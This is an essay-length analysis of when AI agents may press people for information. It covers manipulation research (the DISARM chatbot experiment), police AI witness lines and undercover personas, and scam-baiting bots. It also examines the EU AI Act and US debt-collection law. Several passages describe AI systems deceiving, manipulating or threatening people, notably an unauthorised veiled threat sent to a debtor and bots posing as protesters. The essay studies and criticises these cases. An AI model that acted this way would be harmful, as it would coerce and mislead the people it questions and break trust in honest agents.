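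Outsiders don't have to trust an agent to deal with it safely. A debtor who can check the agency's claims, keep a copy of the conversation and complain to a regulator can rely on rules, which protect him better than affection for the agent would. But some outsiders do come to trust the agent because it pretends to be someone on their side. In *romance baiting*, a scammer builds an online relationship with a stranger to take their money. The victim is an outsider to whoever runs the scam, but feels betrayed as if by a friend or lover. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of whether AI could build such relationships, puts reported American losses from these scams at over $4 billion.

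### Whether distrust spreads

One company's tactics may also make people distrust systems that don't use them. Part of the harm would then fall on others, while the company keeps the information. For example, a caller might lie when a hospital's triage agent asks about drug use for a good reason, because the caller once confided in a chatbot that was gathering data for advertisers.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether people blame AI systems for one another's behaviour. In the first of two experiments, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone's work, or followed normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to do various immoral things.

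Bad behaviour raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human ones, but these increases did not differ significantly in statistical terms. In the second experiment, 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal and rated AIs and humans in general. Reading about a bad AI raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while reading about a bad human barely changed the rating for humans (4.05 and 4.15).

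Some of this generalising is sensible, since two chatbots built on the same model may well share its faults. Manoli and colleagues suggest that the apparent double standard arises because people see AIs as more alike than humans are. But participants also had a lifetime's experience of humans, so they learned very little about people from one more bad human assistant. They still thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally.

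The experiments measured moral judgements about a fictional office, not trust. The DISARM experiment is more direct because its participants talked to a manipulative chatbot themselves. They rated AI assistants in general before the conversation and again after learning about the manipulation.

| Statement about AI assistants | No warnings: before and after | Warnings: before and after |
|---|---|---|
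| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26, 5.04 | 5.22, 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60, 4.54 | 4.61, 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03, 4.52 | 4.83, 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without checking it | 3.29, 2.99 | 3.47, 3.07 |

Every average fell, and all the declines were statistically significant except the one in the belief, among people who weren't warned, that assistants have users' best interests in mind. The declines were modest, at most 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. No group talked to an honest assistant, so it isn't certain how much of the decline came from the manipulation. The researchers also took the second ratings straight after the revelation, when its effect was probably strongest.

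The results are consistent with distrust spreading once people discover a tactic. They don't show that an undiscovered tactic has this effect, and such a tactic may even raise trust in AI until somebody exposes it. A company that expects to stay undetected therefore has little reason to worry about causing distrust.

Lower trust is sometimes justified. Someone who becomes less willing to act on an assistant's advice without checking it may have formed a more accurate view of the assistant. Lower trust does harm when people can't tell honest agents from dishonest ones and withhold information from both. Neither experiment tested whether participants later refused to answer an honest agent's questions or lied to it.

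### Saying that the questioner is an AI

Deployers might lose trust by admitting that their questioner is a machine. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews evidence that similar disclosures make people respond less favourably. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI, largely because the use of AI seemed less legitimate. The effect was smaller among people who already liked AI. In another study, people stopped preferring AI-written answers to human ones once they learned who had written them.

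These studies are about work people did with AI, not machines that ask questions. Someone may think less of a consultant for using AI to write a report and still not mind answering an AI's survey. The closest evidence on questioning comes from Alsaad and colleagues, who had people imagine a consultation and found no significant difference between a chatbot and a doctor communicating by computer.

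Some distrust of AI questioners may be well founded. The human interviewers in *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) objected to letting an AI assistant ask the questions itself. They didn't trust its judgement enough, and because they felt responsible for their interviewees' wellbeing, they thought a human might need to overrule an insensitive question. If people are more guarded with a machine for reasons like these, hiding the fact that they are talking to one deprives them of a sensible precaution. Even if their distrust is only prejudice, which the deployer can try to talk them out of, they are still entitled to decide whom they talk to.

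Learning that they are talking to an AI matters greatly to outsiders who think a stranger in a chat room is a person, but very little to users of an ordinary chatbot, who already know. The DISARM participants had signed up to chat with an AI, and those given no further warnings still trusted it and moved towards the belief it was promoting. Information about the AI's tactics and hidden aims protected the others.

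That kind of warning is much harder to provide. The warnings in the experiment came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. Two people who tried to identify the tactics from the text alone agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them. But a deployer can disclose its own aims without a detector. The bank knew why it wanted to hear about the inheritance and could have told the woman in one sentence.

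Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Something similar might happen when a chatbot discloses why it is asking a question. A woman who learns that her chatbot is asking for her income for marketing purposes may worry that refusing will seem rude, especially after it has helped her for half an hour. The disclosure gives her a real choice only if she can refuse without the chatbot making her feel bad.

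## When an artificial agent may press for an answer

Openness and freedom to refuse are two of seven conditions that might together make an agent's influence legitimate:

1. The deployer has standing to ask, which means a role or relationship that makes the answer its business.
2. The agent is open about who is asking, for whom and why.
3. The person is really free to refuse.
4. The agent says nothing false and implies nothing false.
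5. The agent doesn't exploit the person's weaknesses.
6. Any pressure is in proportion to what is at stake.
7. A human being answers for what the agent does, and the person can appeal to them.

Few people would object to an agent that met all seven conditions. Real questioners often can't meet them all, so it matters which conditions can be relaxed and why.

### The right to ask and the right to silence

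A questioner needs standing because people are entitled to keep their secrets. *A Theory of Ethics to Guide Investigative Interviewing Research* (Neequaye, 2023) adopts the philosopher Sissela Bok's view that control over one's secrets is essential to autonomy. Anyone can ask a stranger what she earns, but this doesn't entitle them to ask again after she refuses, or to make her worse off for refusing. Standing also depends on the question. The insurer of the stolen bicycle has standing to ask when the theft happened, but not who else lives in the customer's house.

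Police claim much stronger standing, since they can make a suspect sit through an interview. Skerker (2010), in *An Ethics of Interrogation*, defends this power within limits. Skerker, who teaches at the United States Naval Academy, builds on natural rights and the idea of a social contract, as Başpınar, in *Sorgu Etiği*, a Turkish review of the book, explains. Neequaye summarises the argument in roughly these steps:

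1. People are morally equal, and each may exercise their rights as long as this doesn't violate anyone else's.
2. Someone who violates another person's rights can no longer expect others to respect all of theirs.
3. So others may restrain the violator, but only as far as it takes to restore equality.

Neequaye adds that liberal democracies leave this restraint to the state, so police may detain a murder suspect and ask where he was that night. But they can't know beforehand whether he has violated anyone's rights, and if he is innocent, he has forfeited none of his own rights. The right to silence partly makes up for this, because police can make him listen to their questions but can't make him answer.

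Skerker holds that everyone's right to a relatively just legal order limits the right to silence. On such a view, a suspect can refuse to help the police, but he can't insist that they stop looking elsewhere for the answer. Başpınar objects that the theory puts a liberal state beyond challenge as long as it meets its citizens' basic needs. This objection is most serious when police question people because of their politics.

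A collection agency doesn't have the powers of the state. A man who won't pay a $900 debt may be violating his creditor's rights, but a court has to decide that. The agency may ask where he works, because it has a legitimate interest in the debt, but it may not force him to answer.

Seidmann and Stein, whom Neequaye cites, argue that the right to silence helps innocent suspects as well as guilty ones, because it makes innocent people's stories more believable. Suppose police question 50 guilty and 50 innocent suspects. If silence looks like an admission, all 100 will tell a story that clears them, and only half the stories will be true. If silence is safe and 30 of the guilty choose it, 50 of the remaining 70 stories are true, or 71%. An artificial agent that punishes silence may likewise get more answers but less reliable ones.

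People can be free to refuse a question and still face consequences for refusing. A pharmacy, for example, can't safely sell some medicines to a customer who won't say what else she takes. But the consequences should come from the missing information, not from the deployer's wish to make refusal unpleasant.

### Tactics that everyone could accept

Whether a questioner may ask and which tactics they may use are separate questions. Skerker (2020), in *What Can Be Asked of Interrogators?*, looks for tactics that police officers, suspects and the rest of the public, including victims, could all accept. Anyone might end up in any of these groups, so everyone has some reason to want crimes solved and suspects treated decently. Skerker would start with the most effective tactics available and choose the ones that best respect people's rights.

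The answer can vary from place to place, because people in a dangerous area might accept more intrusive methods. This makes the test easy to abuse, since police can always claim that reasonable people would agree to whatever the police already do. The test gives clearer results when it rules things out. Skerker concludes that the state can't order undercover officers to take drugs or have sex with a target, because nobody would accept a job that allowed such orders.

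### Openness, truth and weakness

Neequaye proposes two requirements for interview techniques. People should be fully aware, at the time, of what the interviewer is asking, and fully aware of what they are choosing to disclose.

Both requirements count against a technique named after Hanns Scharff, a German air force interrogator in the Second World War. The interviewer is friendly, seems to know everything already, and makes statements for the other person to confirm or correct. A debt-collection agent could write to the debtor, "I see you're still at the bus depot," and he might reply that he works at the hospital now, revealing his employer without realizing that the agent was trying to find out.

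Requiring complete openness would rule out too much, though, including the way PEACE interviewers hold back evidence until a suspect has given his account. Skerker accepts that this kind of silence can deceive suspects, but doesn't think it violates their rights. The condition should therefore require a questioner to disclose who is asking, for whom and why, but not everything it knows.

Even a polite interview can fail to meet that condition. In 2010 a Canadian detective, Jim Smyth, questioned Colonel Russell Williams, whom police strongly suspected of serial rape and murder. Smyth explained Williams's rights and gave a reason for each set of questions, but he implied throughout that police saw Williams as a helpful citizen. Williams provided DNA samples and boot impressions, and didn't ask for a lawyer even when the questions became more pointed. Skerker says that an interrogator who starts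 with an accusation may be more honest about where the suspect stands.

The case against lying is stricter. In *Why Police Shouldn't Be Allowed to Lie to Suspects*, Duncan (2022) starts from two claims that almost everyone accepts: police mustn't lie in court to convict a criminal, and they mustn't beat suspects. Duncan thinks Immanuel Kant's ethics best explains both claims, and that the same reasoning forbids lying to suspects.

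Kant's principle of universal law forbids acting on a rule that would stop working if everyone followed it. If officers lied in court whenever it seemed useful, nobody would believe their testimony. Similarly, a lie about fingerprints works only on a suspect who expects police to be honest in general. Kant's principle of humanity forbids using people merely as means, and Duncan argues that police do this when they try to undermine a suspect's ability to decide rationally.

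Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can explain the ban on perjury by the damage perjury does to the courts. Duncan replies that this doesn't explain why perjury is wrong even when an officer is sure nobody will find out.

Slobogin's *Lying and Confessing* argues that police may deceive a suspect between arrest and formal charge if honest methods have failed, the deception isn't coercive, and the suspect isn't vulnerable, for instance because of youth or prolonged questioning. A lie counts as coercive if the same statement would be impermissibly coercive if it were true. "Your friend has confessed" might pass this test, but "We'll take your children unless you talk" would fail because the threat would be coercive even if police could carry it out.

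Duncan would ban only outright lies and takes no position on statements that mislead without being false. Artificial agents need a wider rule, because a language model that avoids false sentences can still produce true ones that mislead, such as the collection agent's remark about furniture removed from 400 homes.

The condition on weakness protects people whom even an honest question might overwhelm. Neequaye would design each technique for the most vulnerable person it might reach, such as a child or someone prone to confess falsely. An agent can meet this condition and still talk to people who are lonely, tired or worried about something, as nearly everybody is. A kind word affects lonely people most, but an agent can take account of a weakness without exploiting it. For example, if someone is exhausted, the agent could offer to continue tomorrow rather than choose that moment for its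 most intrusive question.

### Proportion and appeal

The requirement that pressure be proportionate follows from Skerker's argument, which permits only as much restraint as restores equality. This is hard to apply in practice because the deployer usually decides how much the answer matters, and a company that wants the answer can easily convince itself that $900 justifies a great deal of pressure.

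An agent also puts pressure on many people. Suppose it slightly frightens 10,000 debtors to recover one very large debt. Consequentialists generally add up these slight fears, and may count the total as a serious harm. Rights theorists hold that people have claims that good results can't simply override, and some of them would compare the creditor's loss with the fear of one debtor at a time. These theorists could tolerate the campaign more readily than consequentialists, provided the agent threatens nobody.

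A human who hears appeals can deal with situations that the agent's instructions don't cover. But someone who approves whatever the agent has done adds nothing, and in an emergency someone could die while the agent waits for permission. The condition therefore requires a person with the authority to change the outcome, but that person doesn't have to approve every question in advance.

### Could the agent admit what it is doing?

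A simpler proposal would replace most of these conditions with a single test, under which influence is acceptable only if it would still work after the questioner disclosed it. Kant proposed a similar test for politics in 1795, arguing that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle can't be made public.

A deployer can run this test as an experiment. Suppose a chatbot normally gets an answer from 60 of every 100 customers, but from only 35 when it adds that the sales department wants to know. This suggests that at least 25 of every 100 answered only because they didn't know the sales department wanted the answer.

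It can't be sufficient to test whether a tactic still works when the person knows it is being used, because open threats pass that test. A blackmailer can explain exactly what he is doing without weakening his threat, and nagging often works just as well on people who recognise it.

Some fair methods fail the test. For example, a detective would spoil an interview by telling the suspect, "I have you on video and I want to see whether you lie about it." The problem disappears if the questioner only has to disclose the general practice, not each use of it. Police can announce that they hold back evidence until suspects have given an account, and their interviews will still work.

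The test should require that a practice still work when the people it affects know about it, not just when it has been disclosed in a public document. Anyone can look up the court decision that lets American police lie about evidence, yet such lies still work because, if Duncan is right, suspects still assume that police are generally honest. This version of the test rules out most deception, but it still allows threats and pressure.

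### What can outweigh a condition

Three of the conditions are absolute: standing, proportion and accountability. Whoever asks must always have standing, though an emergency can give it to them. Nothing can outweigh proportion, because judging proportion already means weighing everything at stake. And even in an emergency, a deployer has no good reason to leave nobody answerable afterwards.

The other four conditions can give way, though not to every consideration:

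| Condition | What may outweigh it | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A serious crime that honest questions can't expose | The deployer's wish for more answers |
| No falsehood | Defence against someone who is wronging others | An innocent person's reluctance to help |
| Freedom to refuse | Immediate danger to life, while it lasts | An unpaid debt |
| No exploiting of weakness | Immediate danger to life, if nothing else will work | Convenience or curiosity |

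Rights theorists would add that no danger justifies threatening a person with violence to get an answer. Consequentialists can imagine exceptions, but many would still want artificial agents never to make such threats, because a model that misjudges one emergency may make the same mistake in thousands of similar cases.

Consequentialists and rights theorists disagree more deeply about whom an agent may deceive. For example, only a thief and his sister, who took no part in the crime, might know where he hid a pensioner's savings. If a lie would work equally well on either and have the same effects, a consequentialist has no reason to prefer lying to the thief. A rights theorist does, because the thief has lost some of his claim to honest treatment and his sister hasn't. Some rights theorists would lie to the sister to save a life, but not to recover the money.

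### Witnesses on a police phone line

TRULEO, an American company that makes AI for police, has announced two tools for questioning witnesses. After a car accident, an officer can direct witnesses to a phone line where an AI asks them questions and writes up a statement during the call. Detectives can also set up a phone number that residents of a particular area can call or text anonymously to say what they saw. The AI interviews them and picks out the most promising leads.

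According to TRULEO, the tools let officers concentrate on the scene, reduce the danger to everyone, and avoid the effects of fatigue and unconscious bias. The announcement's only example of success is a missing-person investigation in Iowa, where police used the company's software to summarise old files. This is not evidence that the interviews work.

Police have standing to ask questions in both settings. The neighbourhood number also makes it easy to refuse, since nobody has to open the door or call. A roadside witness may not realise that she can decline when an officer directs her to the phone line. The AI should tell her that she can, and that it is an AI working for the police.

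Witnesses can also become suspects, as Neequaye points out. If a driver mentions that she was checking a map on her phone, she may not realize that she has incriminated herself. The AI should then tell her that she doesn't have to go on, instead of asking how long she looked at the screen.

The promise of anonymity has to be true. If police can trace the callers, frightened neighbours will have talked because of a lie, and many would have kept quiet if they had known.

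The company also presents its tools as a way to reduce personal contact in domestic disputes. This use is harder to defend because a woman might have to answer the AI's questions with her violent partner beside her. An officer in the room could see him and take her elsewhere to talk.

### Undercover personas

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells American police a system called Overwatch, which talks to people online under invented identities. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported that police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

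Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes a system that scans social media and other open channels for potential suspects, then approaches them under a persona. One persona is Jason, a shy 14-year-old boy who finds it hard to talk to girls. Another is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who speaks the right dialect of Arabic. Other personas include pimps, escorts and protesters.

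In Pinal County, Arizona, six months of using AI online personas, at a cost of nearly half a million dollars, had produced no arrests, although the sheriff's office was following a lead in an arson case. The personas were still controversial in August 2026, when WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) discussed a company offering them to departments across the country. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech and peaceful protest.

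Undercover questioning by humans can sometimes meet the conditions. In what American police call a Perkins operation, an officer poses as a fellow prisoner and befriends a newly arrested suspect. A chief detective told Skerker that 98% of his department's operations in 2016 succeeded, meaning that they produced an admission or a new lead, or cleared the suspect. Three-quarters of the suspects were under investigation for homicide. The deception is serious, but police use it on people they already have grounds to suspect of serious crimes.

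Overwatch might be defensible on similar grounds if police used it only on people they already had good reason to suspect of trafficking. But they have no such grounds for deceiving protesters. Protest isn't a crime, so police lack standing to draw out a student's political contacts, and the deception wouldn't prevent any wrong. Başpınar's worry about putting the state beyond challenge applies directly here.

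Searching for suspects by chatting to strangers is also hard to justify. Suppose police chatbots posing as people befriend 1,000 strangers and find one trafficker. A consequentialist might approve if the trafficker is dangerous enough to justify the harm to free speech once people learn that any online friend could be a police chatbot. A rights theorist would object that the other 999 had given police no reason to deceive them. Some of the 999 may also be trafficking victims, who could incriminate themselves to a chatbot they mistake for another victim.

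Human officers find this work painful. One detective told Skerker that a suspect "leans on you and you gather that information to do him in". Skerker counts lasting harm to officers as a reason to limit what the state may ask of them. A chatbot isn't harmed this way, which removes one objection to using it. But the detectives were distressed partly because they were betraying someone's trust, and that betrayal is just as serious when software does the work.

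Overwatch also fails the accountability condition. Criminal Legal News reports that when Kevin Cavanaugh, then a county supervisor, asked about the program, the chief deputy refused to go into detail because the information was "essentially trade secrets". The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* found in 2026 that the United States still had no consistent national framework for police AI. Even the program's use against traffickers isn't legitimate unless someone outside the department can read the conversations and stop the program.

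### Chatbots that question scammers

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that replies to scam messages while posing as a lonely widower. It plays along until the scammer names the account where the widower should send his savings, and the bank then tries to get that account frozen. The chatbot hides who runs it and why, and almost everything it says about itself is false.

Kant infamously thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Duncan finds this implausible and examines two ways Kantians could allow the lie. Michael Cholbi appeals to the defence of innocent people against aggression. Christine Korsgaard argues that a rule of lying to such murderers wouldn't defeat itself, because the murderer is hiding his purpose and thinks the person who answers the door has no reason to lie to him.

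A scammer is in the same position, since he thinks the widower believes him. A suspect in a police station, however, knows that the police suspect him, so he would expect lies if lying to suspects were general practice. So someone can accept the widower case and still agree with Duncan about interrogation.

The widower also passes the disclosure test if the bank only has to disclose the practice. The bank can announce that chatbots answer some scam messages. Scammers won't know which replies come from real people, so the method can still work, and the uncertainty may drive some of them away.

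The scammer's dishonesty doesn't entitle the bank to everything he knows. The chatbot may ask for the account number, which the bank needs to stop the fraud, but it may not ask for his children's names or threaten him. The chatbot also needs good evidence that it has the right person. A stranger who texts a wrong number isn't a scammer, and the owner of the account may be another victim, whom the gang has tricked into passing on money. Gangs hold some scammers captive and force them to do the work. If one of these captives asks the widower for help, the chatbot should stop pretending to be him and bring in a human.

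### A truthful warning of a lawsuit

Suppose the collection agency decides to sue the man who owes $900, and its agent phones to tell him, "We're filing a claim on Friday. If you tell us your income before then, we can try to agree on instalments instead." The warning is true, the agency is entitled to sue, and his income obviously affects what he can afford each month. This isn't coercion by Wertheimer's test, even if the call frightens him.

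Many warnings are vague. Suppose a debt collection agency sues over three in every 100 debts of a certain size, and its agent tells someone who owes that much, "You could face a lawsuit." The warning is true but probably makes a lawsuit sound likely. The agent could easily add the figure. If far fewer people answer after hearing it, many of the earlier answers came from exaggerated fear, and the agency shouldn't give the warning without the figure.

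The offer of instalments has to be sincere too. In *The Police Can Lie to You* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Hunt counts false promises as fraud. One example is falsely promising a suspect that he won't face a particular charge if he confesses. The agency would wrong the debtor in a similar way if it had already decided to refuse instalments and offered them only to find out what it could take from his wages.

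Rights theorists may be more willing than consequentialists to allow the call. If the man is so anxious that the news could make him ill, a consequentialist might want the agent to say nothing. A rights theorist could answer that the man is entitled to know someone is about to sue him. Neither has a reason to allow a second call with the same warning once the man has understood it and declined to answer.

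### A user who may be about to die

A woman tells her AI assistant that she is going to kill herself tonight. It asks where she is so that it can get help to her. She doesn't want to say, and it asks again.

The danger to her life gives the assistant standing to ask, and it has been open about its purpose. Asking again after a refusal would usually be wrong, but her refusal differs from the debtor's. She is still talking, so she may be undecided, and if she dies she can't change her mind later. Some rights theorists would object that a competent adult may refuse to be rescued. But a crisis can impair judgment, the assistant can't establish her competence from a few messages, and if it wrongly accepts her refusal and she dies, nobody can correct the mistake.

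The assistant may therefore keep pressing after she refuses to answer, while the danger lasts, but it shouldn't mechanically repeat the same question. It can ask whether someone she trusts is nearby, or offer to connect her to a crisis line. If the question about her location is driving her away, the assistant should drop it and keep her talking.

Whether the assistant may lie is a much harder question. The assistant could promise, "I won't tell anyone," and send an ambulance as soon as she gives her address. A consequentialist would probably approve of the lie when considering only this conversation, but might object to it as a general practice, because people in danger would stop confiding in assistants once they knew such promises were false.

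The arguments for lying to the murderer don't clearly apply to her either. She isn't deceiving anyone or attacking anyone else, so she hasn't done anything to lose her claim to be told the truth. A rights theorist could still hold that her life matters more than that claim, but only if an honest appeal has failed. For example, the agent can truthfully say "I want to send someone to be with you", which gives her a reason to answer.

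The assistant may also be wrong about the danger. Suppose 1,000 users mention suicide and 20 of them are in immediate danger. If the assistant presses everyone for a location, it might get help to ten of the 20 but drive away 100 of the other 980, some of whom badly needed to talk. A consequentialist has to weigh the ten who get help against the 100 driven away. For a rights theorist, the 980 keep their right to refuse, because there is no emergency to override it. Both have reason to want the assistant to ask first whether the person is in immediate danger, and to press for a location only if the answer suggests that they are.

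## What law and developers' rules require

A debtor who thinks an agent has threatened him needs a rule that somebody will enforce. Suppose the man who owes $900 refuses to name his employer, and the collection agency's agent texts him, "You have a steady job and a family. It would be a pity to complicate that." Nobody at the agency wrote the message or asked for it. He takes it as a threat and gives the name. Whether the message broke any rule depends mostly on where he lives and who deployed the agent.

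### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices, two of which concern influence. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour even when no one intends them to.

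A practice breaks the ban on manipulation only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide differently.
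4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If the debtor and the agency are in France, the agency's use of the system meets the first condition. The other conditions are harder to assess, and the main guide to them is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

The technique isn't subliminal, because the man can read the text. One of the Commission's examples of a subliminal technique does involve extracting information: a game that reads brain activity through a headset secretly trains players' brains to reveal their bank details. The text also isn't clearly deceptive, because it states nothing false.

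It could well be manipulative. The Act doesn't define the word, but the European Commission applies it to techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. This includes influence that people notice but can't resist, so the agency can't defend itself by pointing out that the man recognised the threat.

The Commission holds that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for example because they learned to do so in training, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require that somebody had a purpose. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the developer has taken suitable precautions. A single odd message might qualify, but the same line in hundreds of conversations, always after a refusal, would be hard to call incidental. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, as the German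 regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a company could still dispute this reading in court.

**Distortion of behaviour.** To make an informed decision, a person has to know the options and their risks. Someone who receives an open threat may know both, but the debtor doesn't, because the agent hasn't told him what the agency would do or whether it would be lawful. Oddly, a veiled threat may therefore fit this condition better than an open one. The Commission partly avoids this result by counting coercion among the things that can distort behaviour.

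The authorities can ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it targets, so they wouldn't have to prove that this man would otherwise have kept quiet. If the agent tailors its messages to each debtor, they can also consider the effect on him in particular.

The case probably fails on the requirement of significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Commission would consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed. The man can't take back his employer's name, but if the result is a court order deducting money from his wages for a debt he really owes, that is hard to call significant harm.

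The case would be stronger if the agent had texted him every night until he became ill, or had sent the same threat to 100,000 people. The Commission gives insomnia caused by AI-driven harassment as an example of psychological harm that becomes physical.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission thinks being over-indebted can count, even temporarily. Under this ban, the authorities still have to show significant harm, but not that the agent impaired the man's ability to make an informed decision.

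Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely customer whose bank's chatbot befriends her to learn about her inheritance would therefore have to rely on the general ban on manipulation. If she loses nothing by answering, that ban doesn't protect her either.

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. A narrow interpretation makes sense for a law meant for the worst cases, but it leaves most of the pressure and insinuation in everyday questioning to other laws.

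European consumer law fits the debtor's case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive practices whether or not they cause significant harm, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that it can apply to debt collection. Courts consider how persistent the trader was, whether its language was threatening, and whether it threatened action it couldn't legally take. The agency's best defence is that the directive protects decisions about transactions, such as whether and how to pay, and that naming an employer isn't such a decision.

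Data protection law requires companies to collect personal data fairly and transparently. An agency that got a name through a veiled threat would struggle to show that it had complied.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, developers must design systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

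An agent can meet Article 50's disclosure duty by introducing itself as an AI and still threaten a debtor. The article doesn't require it to explain who wants the information or why.

Systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime are exempt, subject to safeguards, unless the public can use them to report crimes. If national law authorised it, a European police force could therefore deploy an undercover persona like those of Overwatch without revealing that it is an AI. But witnesses who called a police phone line to report a crime would have to be told if an AI answered.

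The exception removes only the duty to disclose, so police are still subject to the bans on manipulation and exploitation. Systems used solely for national security, including intelligence gathering, fall outside the Act, so a European intelligence service could run a modern version of Analiza without violating the Act.

Some agents may also try to detect fear in a person's voice. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that organisations using emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. This duty, too, has an exception for criminal investigations.

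The parts of the Act that matter most here are now in force, though they came in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on manipulation and exploitation began to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The disclosure duties began to apply, and formal enforcement of the bans began |
| 2 December 2026 | Generative systems already on the market in August had to start marking their output as artificial |

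Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* describes the start of formal enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the December deadline comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published in July. The deadline concerns synthetic content and does not allow extra time for telling people that they are talking to a machine.

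### Bots and debt collectors in the United States

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulation by AI. Several states require bots to identify themselves, but under different conditions.

California's law, in force since 2019, forbids using an undisclosed bot online to deceive someone in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it doesn't cover a bot that asks a debtor where he works. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI in a consumer transaction if the customer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law is broader and requires a notice whenever a business uses a chatbot in a way that might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human. A separate California law requires companion chatbots to be identified as such if a reasonable user might mistake them for a person.

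None of these disclosure rules would stop the veiled threat.

The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act is much more useful to him. It doesn't mention artificial agents, but it regulates the business that collects the debt and covers communication "through any medium", so an agency is as responsible for what it sends through software as it is for its letters.

The Act forbids conduct whose natural consequence is to harass, oppress or abuse someone. Because this wording concerns the conduct's effect, the man doesn't have to prove that anyone at the agency meant to frighten him. The Act also forbids collectors to threaten action they can't legally take. To decide what a message threatens, many courts ask how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand it. This test resembles Camp's reasonable-hearer standard but also protects people who are more gullible than that hearer.

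An unsophisticated debtor could easily take "It would be a pity to complicate that" to mean that the agency will tell his employer or family about the debt, which the Act generally forbids. If so, the message probably breaks the law. The agency could argue that the violation was an honest error, but would have to show that it had procedures reasonably designed to prevent such errors. That would be difficult for an agency that told a language model to get an answer and never read the logs.

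Federal rules also limit some kinds of pressure. A collector who phones more than seven times in seven days about a debt is presumed to be harassing the debtor, and one who texts must let the debtor opt out. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers who use them generally need prior consent.

The biggest gap is that the Act mainly covers outside collectors, so a bank that collects its own loans under its own name could send the same text without breaking the Act. Some states, including California, have extended similar rules to lenders.

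### Could a machine torturer escape the law?

The United Nations Convention against Torture defines torture, roughly, as intentionally inflicting severe physical or mental suffering for a purpose such as getting information. The definition applies only if a public official inflicts the suffering, instigates it, or at least consents to it or acquiesces in it. The collection agency is a private company, so its threatening text can't be torture under this definition, however cruel it is.

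McAllister argues that even a state could escape the Convention by letting a machine question its prisoners:

1. Torture requires someone to inflict severe suffering intentionally.
2. A human torturer both does the act and has the intention. With an autonomous machine, the machine does the act, and the intention has to be found somewhere else.
3. If machines can't intend anything, the machine isn't a torturer, and the officials who used it can say that they wanted only information.
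4. If people come to believe that machines do have intentions, the officials can blame a "rogue" machine.
5. Either way, a prisoner could suffer what would otherwise be torture, and nobody might be liable.

The third step has a precedent. When the United States joined the Convention in 1994, it declared that torture requires a specific intent to inflict severe suffering. After the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers used this declaration to defend brutal interrogations. They argued that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain lacked the required intent if pain wasn't his precise objective. An official who gave the job to a machine could use the same excuse more plausibly, because he might not know what the machine would do.

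McAllister doubts that existing forms of liability would fill the gap. Suing the manufacturer might lead only to a payment by its insurer, which is a poor response to torture. Commanders are responsible for crimes they knew or should have known about, but even the programmers may be unable to predict what a complex system will do.

She therefore proposes an additional protocol to the Convention. It would define torture by what happened to the prisoner rather than by anyone's intention, and hold people responsible for abuses they could have foreseen. Countries would meet regularly to check that the protocol still suited the technology. She also wants it to cover threats of torture, since a prisoner alone with a machine may believe that only a human could show mercy.

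The obvious reply is that the deployer's intention is enough. An official who uses a machine to make a prisoner suffer until he talks intends that suffering as much as if he used a whip. He may still be guilty if he leaves the choice of method to the machine. McAllister herself cites a ruling of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that someone who orders an act, aware that it is substantially likely to lead to a crime, has accepted that crime. She also cites a German case in which recklessness was enough.

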